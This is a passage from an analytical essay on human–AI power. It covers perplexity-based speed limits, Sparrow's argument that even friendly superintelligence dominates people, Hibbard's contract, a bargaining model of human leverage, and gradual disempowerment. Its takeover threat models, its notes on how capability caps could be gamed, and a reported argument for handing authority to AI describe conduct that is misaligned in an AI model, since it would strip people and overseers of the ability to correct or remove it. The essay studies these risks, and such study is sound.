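Pachocki also published scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 (2022), measured on code from the company's own files. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year in the earlier period and has risen by about 17% a year since.

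Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that those scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models became much more capable in that time, mostly through later stages of training, so a limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have reflected their progress.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores, offered to work on shared measures and called this one an excellent research tool. But it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches the model skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Kaplan objects that a limit on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes models capable,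 be easy to game and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection, also about structure, is that a limit could make machines' abilities more uneven. If the limit pushed developers towards reinforcement learning, and that method works best where a computer can check the answers, machines could keep improving at mathematics and programming while their general understanding of the world did not.

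In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, newer ones still scored higher on an index that combines many tests, and scores rose at 52% of the pace of the best models (plausible range 35% to 75%). A cap might then at most halve the speed of progress, so a match that would have lasted seven months might last fourteen. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, whose developers would try harder to improve them in other ways if perplexity were capped.

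Models from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models both give "chocolate" a probability of one eighth. One treats the word as a single token and has a loss of 2.08. The other splits it into three tokens, gives each a probability of one half, and has an average loss of 0.69 per token. The second appears far better, though both predicted the word equally well. Measuring loss per letter would fix this, provided that every company also used the same test text.

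Perplexity also has no score that corresponds to human intelligence. People do not learn by predicting billions of tokens, so a person's score would reveal little about their intelligence. To limit how far machines may exceed people, developers would have to place both on one scale and measure the distance between them, which Lewis says nobody can yet do. Tying the first limit to people's ability to monitor models partly avoids the problem, because testers could plant faults in a model's work and count how many of them people catch. This would show whether people can still supervise the machine, but not whether the two are equals.

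Developers can also slow down. Landymore reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a speed limit on the same day as OpenAI's post and delayed the first stage of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones. Six weeks is well under half of METR's doubling time, so a single delay of that length would prolong a match only slightly.

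### Enhancing people

People could try to keep up instead. Landymore quotes Altman as saying the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow". That growth could come from better education, AI assistants and perhaps one day additions to the brain. Education alone looks too slow, because it takes almost two decades to bring one person to adulthood and the next generation has to start from the beginning.

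AI assistants improve as fast as the models they run on, so a person with a good one can produce much better work each year. But most of the added ability is in the assistant. A councillor who reads out a speech written by a machine is no better at thinking and may be unable to answer questions about it. A device joined closely to the brain might make the ability the person's own. But the device would have to do a growing share of the thinking to keep up with other machines, so the person might have to become more like machines in structure to match them in degree.

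Enhancement could also divide humans from one another. Hibbard warned in 2011 of a feedback loop in which people's wealth depends on their intelligence, and their intelligence depends on how large a brain they can afford. The same could happen without surgery if the machines serving some people were more intelligent than those serving others.

An invented example shows how the feedback works. Ann has £100,000, which buys ordinary intelligence, and Ben has £120,000, which buys 20% more. As they grow richer, the intelligence they can buy rises in proportion to their wealth. Their rate of return is also proportional to their intelligence, so someone of ordinary intelligence gains 50% in a decade and someone twice as intelligent gains 100%. After one decade Ann has £150,000 and Ben has £192,000. After three, Ann has about £607,000 and Ben about £1.08 million. Ben's lead has grown from 20% to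 79%, although the same rules apply to both. If intelligence had not affected their returns, the lead would have stayed at 20%.

The result depends on money continuing to buy intelligence at the same rate. If each further improvement cost much more than the last, the rich would gain less from their extra spending and the gap would widen more slowly. Governments could also pay for enhancement, as they pay for schools. But they would have to keep paying for upgrades, since a basic device that was generous when issued might leave its users at a disadvantage a decade later.

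In Hibbard's scenario, the conversation barrier would eventually separate some humans from others too, and exclude most people from social decisions. He thought the greatest danger from AI was the combination of superior intelligence with human nature, which power corrupts. He predicted that people would support designs that stopped AI from taking control of everyone, but that politics would tend to favour joining AI to the wealthy and powerful.

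The proposals of late 2026 fit the first half of that prediction, since they focus on keeping humanity in control of AI. In its statement, OpenAI does address the concentration of power, and credits commercial competition with helping to prevent it. Competition may stop one company from owning all the best machines, but rich customers can still buy more of them than poor customers can.

Enhancing people could also raise the limits on machines, because Altman would let those limits rise with human capabilities. If regulators measured the most enhanced people, every upgrade that a few people bought would allow stronger machines, and everyone else would fall further behind both the enhanced people and the machines. If regulators measured ordinary adults instead, the limits would not rise until ordinary adults were enhanced.

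## Whether greater capability amounts to domination

If nobody holds machines near the human level, people may have to live alongside minds far more capable than their own. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this alone would make people unfree, even if the machines were devoted to human welfare. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, under which nobody is free while living at another's mercy.

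### Pettit's account of domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when its holder is free to choose whether to use it and nothing forces the holder to respect what the people affected judge to be their interests.

Suppose a landlord can evict a tenant whenever he likes. He is friendly and has never evicted anyone, but the tenant still hesitates to complain about the damp. On Pettit's account, the landlord dominates the tenant. If the law allows eviction only for unpaid rent, and the tenant can challenge it in court, the landlord can still evict, but no longer at will.

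The main rival view is *negative liberty*, best known from Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). On this view, people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want, so the tenant with the friendly landlord is as free as a homeowner. The two views also differ about law. A ban on dumping rubbish in rivers slightly reduces everyone's negative liberty. On Pettit's view, it need not make anyone less free if the government has to answer to citizens' interests and citizens can effectively contest what it does.

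Pettit's *eyeball test* is an informal way to detect domination. People pass it if they can look one another in the eye in daily life without needing to bow or flatter. Rich and poor citizens can both pass if neither is at the other's mercy. The test assumes that people judge their own relationships accurately, but they may not. A contented servant might look his master in the eye even though the master could evict him on a whim. The test would be even less reliable for machines, because a developer could train one to sound confident or meek whatever its real position.

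### The pets of kind owners

Sparrow starts from a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made in 1970. Minsky said that once computers had control, people would survive "at their sufferance" and, with luck, might become their pets. Many researchers who take this danger seriously have tried to work out how to make a superintelligent AI friendly, so that it would look after people. Sparrow thinks that friendliness would leave the main problem unsolved. His argument runs roughly as follows:

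1. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices.
2. People could not effectively resist, because the AI could outwit any attempt to limit its power.
3. Only the AI's own motives would then make it respect people's interests, so its power over them would be arbitrary.
4. Arbitrary power to interfere is domination, even if its holder never uses it.
5. People would therefore live under domination, however friendly the AI was.

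A dog with a kind owner may be free to roam the house, but only as long as the owner allows it. Sparrow expects that people whose freedom depended on an AI in the same way would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere with people only for their own good. Sparrow replies that a dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good is still a dictator. A better objection is that the AI could ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow agrees that AI can be useful in this way, but he argues that the government of a free state must do more than listen. Citizens must also be able to stop it when its reasons do not convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. If people could not remove the AI, it could stop consulting them at any time.

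Sparrow concludes that the risk of superintelligence gives people a strong reason to halt research that might produce it. He allows that in some circumstances they should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, but says they should see this prospect as a threat rather than a promise. He also suspects that the subject gets little attention partly because the organisations that fund research on friendly AI themselves have a great deal of power over other people.

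### Hibbard's contract

Hibbard proposed a social contract that would allow greater-than-human intelligence only to minds that value everyone's long-term life satisfaction. This contract depends on the friendliness that Sparrow thinks is insufficient. Hibbard had little faith in rules that restrict what such a mind may do, and he quoted the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that a greater intelligence will always find a way around the measures of a lesser one. He therefore wanted designers to build minds that would not want to evade such rules.

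Hibbard proposed that the mind judge people's well-being from how they expressed it, and give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness. Suppose a policy would make nine residents happier by one unit each and a tenth unhappier by five. With equal weights, the total is plus four and the mind would adopt the policy. If unhappiness counts double, the total is minus one and the mind would reject it. Hibbard hoped this weighting would prevent a majority from oppressing a minority. The mind would also count every dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it could never raise the total by killing someone miserable. It would acquire more computing power only if it predicted a net gain in other people's happiness.

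The contract meets part of Pettit's standard, since the mind would have to take account of people's interests as they see them. But it gives people no way to contest the result, whereas they can vote out a council. If the mind calculated that closing every pub would make the town more satisfied over thirty years, it would count the residents' anger against closing them, but the pubs would still close if the predicted benefit was larger.

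People could enforce the contract only before the mind existed, by refusing to let anyone build a mind without the right values. After that, whether the mind kept its promise would depend on its motives. Hibbard and Sparrow agree that people could not control such a mind from outside. Hibbard therefore considers the choice of motives crucial, while Sparrow thinks no choice would be enough. Hibbard's contract might still protect people's welfare well, depending on how closely aligned the mind would have to be once people had no leverage over it, but it would not free them from domination.

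### Surgeons, rich citizens and armies

The second step of Sparrow's argument moves from superior intelligence to uncontrolled power by claiming that people could not resist. He does not defend this claim, which he calls "an article of faith" in writing about superintelligence. Among humans, great ability often comes without uncontrolled power. A surgeon knows far more medicine than the patient and operates while the patient is unconscious, but the patient has to consent first, other surgeons can recognise malpractice, and a court can punish it. The law stops billionaires from taking a neighbour's land, though it is worse at stopping them from buying political influence. Many armies obey civilian governments that they could quickly defeat.

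These checks require that nobody can defeat or do without everyone else, but they don't require anyone to match the surgeon's skill or the billionaire's fortune. Several police officers can arrest the surgeon. The billionaire needs staff, customers and a bank. A general planning a coup needs thousands of soldiers to obey, many of whom have relatives among the people they would have to shoot. Hobbes similarly said that the weak can kill the strong by joining with others. The rule of law therefore depends on a rough equality between each powerful person and everyone else combined.

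Machines could remove this equality. Hibbard warned that intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry to the whole of society. They argue that economies, states and cultures have reliably served human interests only because they needed humans to take part. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, but less so if most of its money comes from taxes on AI profits. No machine has to seek power for this to happen, because organisations that keep employing people lose out to those that replace them, and the winners can use their wealth to influence politics.

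The claim that institutions served people *only* because they needed those people may be too strong, since governments also protect people who cannot work or fight. But governments have needed the voters and officials who insist on this protection, so the example does not show that humans would still be protected if none of them were needed.

Capability therefore matters less than whether anyone can restrain it. A machine that bakes no better than a human but costs a tenth as much may weaken humans' position more than a machine that is brilliant at mathematics but runs on a single computer its owner can unplug. Sparrow's conclusion follows for a machine that could overpower or outwit humans and all other machines together, but not for every machine that is cleverer than a person, nor for several superintelligent machines with different aims, each able to expose or stop the others. With several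 such machines, humans might be safe from any single one, but only through a balance of power that they could do little to maintain, like a small country between two large rivals.

On a strict reading of Pettit's definition, everyone is always dominated, because any thousand people could overpower any one of their neighbours. A defender of the definition can reply that a thousand strangers are not a single agent who can interfere at will, because they would first have to agree on a plan and trust one another to carry it out. A machine with a thousand copies that share its aims would not have that problem, so copying can give it dominating power even if no single copy is stronger than a person.

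### An AI that cannot want to interfere

Some researchers hope to build an AI that would never act against humanity because it would never want to. Sparrow admits that such a machine tests the limits of the idea of domination, but he argues that if the AI merely never *wanted* to harm people, it could still do so if it wanted to, and people would still be subject to its will. They would be free only if its design made the desire to harm them impossible. Sparrow is unsure whether a machine with such limits on its desires would count as an agent, or as genuinely intelligent. He also doubts that humans could impose these limits on a superintelligence. If they succeeded, they might lock in a mistake, because the machine's fixed idea of human interests could come to differ from people's own.

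The first reply is the hardest to assess, because every human safeguard also depends on somebody's motives. A court order protects the tenant only if the police are willing to enforce it. If any protection that depends on good motives leaves people under domination, then nobody has ever been free. But a legal system relies on many people with separate motives, and an honest officer can replace a corrupt one. Under the AI, people's protection would depend entirely on the motives of one agent that nobody could replace. A machine that could not want to interfere would remove even that danger, if the limit were permanent. If its developer could loosen the limit with an update, the developer, rather than the machine, might dominate everyone.

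### Humans as the dominating party

Domination does not require the stronger party to be cleverer. A prison warder may be much less intelligent than a prisoner and still decide when the prisoner eats. An owner who could switch off, delete or retrain a machine of human-level ability without answering to anyone would fit Pettit's definition closely, if the machine had choices of its own to make. Retraining would even go beyond a landlord's power to deter a tenant from complaining, because it could remove the machine's wish to complain.

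Power over a machine is troubling only if the machine, unlike a boiler, can be wronged. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) assumes that some future AIs will matter morally for their own sake, and asks whether people may create them as servants. He considers the case most favourable to the owners, in which the servants are about as sophisticated as humans, want only to serve, and enjoy it. They never have to do anything immoral, have had the same desires since they came into existence, and could leave whenever they liked.

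Bales argues that creating such servants would still damage their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves. All their desires would come from someone else's. A servant would want to vacuum, for example, because a human wanted a clean room. Bales compares this with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife so devoted to her husband that she wears what he likes and invites only the guests he wants. She seems to lack self-respect even though, unlike the servants, she has some wishes of her own. Bales also objects to how the servants would get their desires. Parents, physics and biology shape everyone, but the servants' makers would have chosen these desires for their own benefit, which Bales thinks disrespects the servants as agents.

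Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends the opposite view, that people may design robots of human-like intelligence to want to serve. Bales discusses two arguments connected with Petersen's work. The first is that few people object to breeding labradors to enjoy fetching. Bales replies that labradors have many desires of their own, and often want to go on fetching long after their owners have had enough. The second is that a happy servant is no worse off than if it had never existed, so nobody has harmed it. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. His examples are a husband secretly changing his wife's restaurant order to something healthier, and a couple having a child in order to sell it into slavery, even if the child's life would be worth living.

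The slavery example supports Bales well, though some of its force may come from the suffering people associate with slavery, which his servants would not experience. He says he may be wrong, and presents his argument as a strong reason against creating servants rather than an absolute ban. The philosopher Chomanski thinks that building servants with humanlike moral status may well be immoral, but that criminal law should not forbid it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile.

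Bales's servants are free to leave, so the wrong he describes differs from domination. An owner could give up the off switch and still have a servant with no wishes of its own, and a machine with rich and independent goals could still be entirely in its owner's power.

Bales acknowledges that people have good reasons to keep AI as a tool, because a machine that pursues only what they want is more useful and less likely to harm them. His argument is in tension with Sparrow's, because the machine least dangerous to human freedom would be one that could not want to act against people, and building such a machine comes close to creating the willing servant that Bales objects to. Giving the machine some desires of its own, as Bales suggests, would help, but each desire that people could not overrule might give it a reason to resist them. Sparrow sees "a profound tension between AI's freedom and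 our own". People could avoid this tension by building only machines that do not matter morally, but Bales doubts that anyone understands moral status well enough to be confident of doing so.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give to superintelligent AI. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people in the industry accepted this future because they thought it was inevitable, whether or not they thought it was good. He urged his listeners to reject it.

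Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue by analogy that it makes sense for people to drive much less once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that where lives or safety were at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

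Rival executives had already objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their "agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch".

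Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

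In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objected that nobody had voted for AI companies' attempt to replace people with machines. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argued that Amodei's writing, and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic, made it reasonable to infer support for a handover to AI.

The executives all said that people should keep control, so their stated positions were closer than their tone suggested. The writer Scott Alexander, by contrast, defends handing control over. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as preferring to let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and how most of humanity would have consented.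 On Pettit's account, even if the AI was benevolent and everyone had consented, people would still be dominated from the moment they could no longer change their minds.

The comparison with self-driving cars leaves out whether people will still be able to take back the tasks they delegate. A country can ban self-driving cars if they start killing people, so it keeps its power over them. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government depends on people keeping that ability, and they could lose it one task at a time. Suppose a town lets an AI run its floodgates because it makes fewer mistakes than the engineers do, and the council can cancel the arrangement at any annual review. Twenty years later, the engineers have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and the town has built houses on land that only the AI can keep dry. The council still has the legal right to cancel, but doing so would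 flood the houses.

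## What a weaker party can secure by bargaining

A council that depends too heavily on the floodgate AI to cancel its contract can still ask for better terms. How much it gets depends on what each side would lose if they failed to agree. Mohseni models the same problem for humanity and AI as a whole. His results bear on premise 2 because they suggest that a gap in ability matters less than whether the stronger side needs the weaker one.

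### The model

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff grows with x, though each addition helps less than the one before:

human payoff = 1 − e^(−s × x)

Here s measures how much humans can do with their resources. Before AI, s was 1 and humans had everything, so their share x was also 1 and their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. This payoff is the baseline, b_H. AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so s rises and humans need a smaller share to be as well off as before. Mohseni calls this share x_h. If s is 5, x_h is 0.2, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

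The AI's output towards its own goal depends on three numbers. Its capability, κ, is how much it produces from each unit of resources. The threshold x̄ is the smallest share that sustains the human workers, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps if humans get less than that share:

AI's output = κ × (1 − x) if x is at least x̄

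AI's output = θ × κ × (1 − x) if x is below x̄

The parameter θ measures how much an AI can produce without humans, from nothing at θ = 0 to its full output at θ = 1. The AI's alignment, α, is the weight it gives the human payoff alongside its own output.

The AI's own baseline is what it would get with all the resources and no human help. If it cares nothing for humans, that baseline is θκ. The relationship is a mutualism only if the agreement leaves both sides above their baselines.

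### How a peaceful bargain can leave humans worse off

People who bargain compare an offer with what they would have if they refused it. This outcome, called the disagreement point in bargaining theory, may leave them with much less than they had before the other side arrived. A shopkeeper who pays a gang £50 a week to leave the shop alone prefers paying to refusing, but would be better off if the gang had never come to town.

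In the model, humans who fail to reach an agreement lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI payoff. They might lose it in a fight or in competition for land and energy. Mohseni assumes that the two sides settle on the division that maximises this product, which generalises a rule devised by the mathematician John Nash:

(human gain over disagreement)^(1 − p) × (AI's gain over disagreement)^p

The number p represents the AI's bargaining power, which reflects advantages such as patience and speed. A higher p gives the AI a larger share.

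The table shows the rule's results for an AI with no alignment and an independence of 0.5, with s set to 5 and x̄ to 0.1, assuming that if the talks failed, humans would lose half their pre-AI payoff and the AI would lose only human help.

| Situation | Human share | Human payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100% | 0.63 |
| Agreement, p = 0.5 | 24% | 0.70 |
| Agreement, p = 0.85 | 13% | 0.48 |
| Agreement, p close to 1 | 10% | 0.39 |
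| No agreement | – | 0.32 |

With equal bargaining power, humans end up better off than before AI. When p is 0.85, they lose about a quarter of their former payoff, but they accept because they would lose half by refusing. There is no fighting and no waste. When p is close to 1, the AI gives humans only enough to keep them working. This is true even if the AI could produce nothing without them, just as the only employer in a remote town can pay low wages to miners it needs.

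Mohseni uses the pre-AI baseline because people who hope for a partnership with AI expect to gain from it. He does not claim that this baseline measures fairness. If AI made the world a hundred times richer and humans ended up slightly better off than before, the relationship would count as a mutualism, though few people would call it equal.

### What trade can do without alignment

An AI with no alignment gives humans resources only to keep its own production going. Human help raises its productivity from θ to 1, so the most it will pay for that help is a share of 1 − θ. Humans need at least x_h to be as well off as before, and the AI gets their help only if they receive at least x̄. Both sides can therefore do better than their baselines only if:

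θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With x̄ at 0.1 and x_h, the share of resources humans need, at 0.2, trade can work only while the AI's independence, θ, is below 0.8. An AI with a capability of 10 and an independence of 0.7 can produce 7 units alone. If it gives humans a quarter of the resources, it keeps 7.5 units and humans get a payoff of 0.71, so both sides gain. If its independence is 0.9, it can produce 9 units alone, but giving humans even the 20% they need would leave it with 8, so it would lose by trading.

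The condition does not depend on the AI's capability. If the AI were a hundred times as capable, it would still compare 750 units with 700 in the first case and 800 with 900 in the second, and make the same choices. On this account, a machine far more capable than humans could still be a good trading partner if it needed people to run its power stations, while a machine of human ability might have no use for people if it owned automated mines and factories.

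This counts against premise 2 as it stands, since a gap in degree does not by itself end mutual benefit. But Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, learning to do all human work while robots take over chipmaking. The model does not prove this, and if new tasks for humans kept appearing, AI might always depend on them.

Humans also have leverage if they can disrupt what the AI is trying to do. Let γ be the loss they can cause, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. The two kinds of leverage add up, so an AI without alignment will leave humans above their baseline only if x_h is below 1 − θ + γ. A fully independent AI gains nothing from human help, so in the example humans would have to be able to destroy more than 20% of its output.

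A threat to destroy output gives humans less leverage against a more capable AI. If humans could destroy three units, that would be 30% of what an AI with a capability of 10 could produce, but only 3% if its capability were 100. The threat would also have to keep working year after year against a party that would be better off without humans. If humans lost both kinds of leverage, they would be in the position of Hume's weak creatures.

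If several AIs competed for human partners, they would raise their offers until humans received the full value of their help. But at an independence of 0.9, that value is 10% of the resources, and more bidders would not increase it.

Trade can also fail where the condition holds. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. The condition held in 62% of them, but both sides came out ahead without alignment in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts.

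### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour, and a human doctor only $200 worth. The same computing power could instead produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200, compared with not much more than $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and nobody does the engineering.

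The doctor is worse than the AI at everything, but she gives up less by seeing patients than the AI would. Economists call this comparative advantage. Smith argues that it would persist even if computing became cheaper, because a richer society would find more uses for AI, and the AI's time would still be better spent on other work. People that rich might readily pay $2,000 to see a human doctor.

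Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that humans add something, so that θ is below 1, and not that they add enough to secure the share they need. If Smith's example were the whole economy, the doctor would add $200 to the $2,000 that the AI could make alone, or about 9% of the total. The AI's independence, θ, would be about 0.91, and it would not pay the 20% share that humans need in the earlier example. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks while earning a fraction of what they earn now.

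Smith's argument also requires a limit on the amount of AI that does not also limit humans. Computing power can be that limit because people do not need it to live, but energy and land cannot, because people need both. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith calls this the real economic danger and favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. He expects most governments to step in before people starve. His case therefore relies on both trade and people having enough political power to make governments act. He also assumes that humans will own the AI and receive its profits.

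Human productivity may not stay fixed either. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that people who expect to compete with AI may stop investing in new skills and have fewer successful people to learn from. Their productivity could then fall so far that replacing them would be profitable even in the work they were relatively good at. He presents this as part of an unlikely but extreme scenario.

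So far, the effect on jobs seems to depend on how employers use AI. According to research that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reviews, employment has fallen mainly in occupations where AI does the work, and has held steady or grown where AI supports human judgement. Workers in the second group still have leverage, but their current position may be a poor guide to the future. Smith describes an economic model by Korinek and Suh in which human labour complements machines until the machines take over the last task, and wages then suddenly collapse. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that firms may replace their staff gradually, but that in an industry already divided between all-human and all-machine firms, a small advance in AI may eliminate every all-human firm at once. If the change is sudden, high wages would give little warning that people were about to lose their leverage.

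### Whose leverage it is

Humans bargain as separate parties. If an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, each has a reason to undercut the others, until the deal leaves them no better off than having no agreement. Mohseni shows that this happens however badly the AI needs the input. People have leverage only if they control something the AI cannot get elsewhere, or if its suppliers act together, as workers do in a union.

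He also worked out an example in which 5% of people control the chips and other inputs an AI depends on. The AI has a capability of 100, and the other 95% of people have less bargaining power than the small group and more to lose in a conflict. The small group stays above its baseline until the AI's independence reaches 0.92, even if the AI has no alignment. The majority needs the AI to have an alignment of 0.81 to stay above its own baseline when independence is only 0.5. This difference comes from the assumptions about bargaining power and the cost of conflict. If those were the same for both groups, the majority would need no alignment at 0.5. Control over chips may therefore preserve human leverage without helping most humans much, unless the people who have that control care about the rest.

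Kulveit and colleagues describe how ordinary people could lose their leverage over institutions in the same way. Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of its spending. Firms mostly make what people want because people earn the money to buy it. If AI did most of the work, people could still vote and boycott, but firms and governments would lose little by ignoring them.

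*Rentier states*, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue, provide some evidence for this. These governments depend less on taxpayers, tend to be less answerable to them, and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Carvalho similarly argues that the advanced economies built their welfare states, including pensions, unemployment insurance and public education, to head off socialist revolution. If the wealthy no longer needed or feared workers, they would have less reason to keep paying for these programs or to agree to a universal basic income.

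A basic income would also reverse the dependence between a government and its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that taxes AI firms and pays everyone an allowance no longer needs tax revenue from its citizens, who now rely on it for income. The allowance could leave people better off than they were before AI and still give the government leverage over them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable or grow richer but lose their influence over how society develops. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more art and reach wider audiences than before but have little influence within the states around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy because machines have outbid them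 for land and energy. Either outcome would end equality, but only absolute disempowerment would leave humans worse off than before AI.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks this account leaves out how people would react. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, so in their account society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects conflict and organised resistance, perhaps well before the machines are capable enough to justify it. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe the bank will fail, and so cause it to fail. People who expected to lose their leverage might likewise use it early.

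That is a reasonable objection to treating the decline as inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they expect firms that profit from AI to use their influence against it. Resistance would also have to come while people still had something to withhold, since a general strike has little force once machines can do the strikers' jobs. And it would have to be organised well enough to stop groups from undercutting one another.

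### How much alignment would replace leverage

Once an AI is fully independent and humans cannot hurt it, only its alignment can keep them above the baseline. To leave humans the share x_h, the AI has to give up κx_h of its own output, and humans gain b_H. It will do this only if the human gain, weighted by α, is worth more to it than the output it gives up, weighted by 1 − α. The alignment required is therefore at least:

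κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

This minimum applies whatever rule the two sides use to divide the resources. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it needs to be somewhat more aligned. In the table, x_h is always 0.2.

| AI's capability κ | Minimum alignment under any rule | Alignment needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

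At a capability of 10, the AI has to give a unit of human payoff at least three times the weight of a unit of its own output, and at 100, about 32 times. The exact figures depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, but in any fixed units, the share of the total weight that the AI has to give the human payoff approaches 1 as its capability grows.

A more capable AI can do more with the land that humans occupy, so it gives up more by leaving that land to them. This holds only if the AI's goal is insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it, relative to their value to humans, as it grows more capable. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with copies of a poem would have such a goal, but one that wanted a single perfect translation would have no use for more land once it had finished. In Mohseni's calculations, about 42% of the combinations needed an alignment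 of 0.9 or more when the value grew with capability. None did when he repeated the calculations without that growth.

An AI also has to be aligned with the right thing. Suppose it learns to care about people's satisfaction ratings, and the ratings only half reflect how well people are doing. In the model, an apparent alignment of 0.98 would then count as only 0.96, which is too low for an AI with a capability of 100.

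One objection is that economic growth will shrink the share of resources humans need. If the AI's capability rises from 10 to 100 while s rises from 5 to 50, humans need only 2% of the resources instead of 20%, and the minimum alignment stays at 0.76. Mohseni accepts the arithmetic but doubts that s can keep pace with capability forever, since technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only so far. Needing less also doesn't give an AI with no alignment a reason to provide for humans. A fully independent AI would lose a little output by leaving them 2% and would get nothing in return.

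Barnett (2024) also objects, in the discussion below his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, that as humans lose influence, AIs can harm them more easily but have less reason to. He gives the example of hunter-gatherers, who rarely stand in the way of anyone's plans today because they control so little. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to fight them.

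This is a good argument against expecting an independent AI to attack humans as rivals, but it is weaker if the AI wants what humans have. Farmers and settlers wanted land and took it from many hunter-gatherers who posed little threat to them. Barnett anticipates a similar comparison with wild animals, which lose their forests to people who mean them no harm. He thinks humans would fare better than animals because they can negotiate agreements and might enhance themselves to keep up. AIs might also adopt norms that protect weaker agents because each of them could one day be weaker than a newer model, much as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old.

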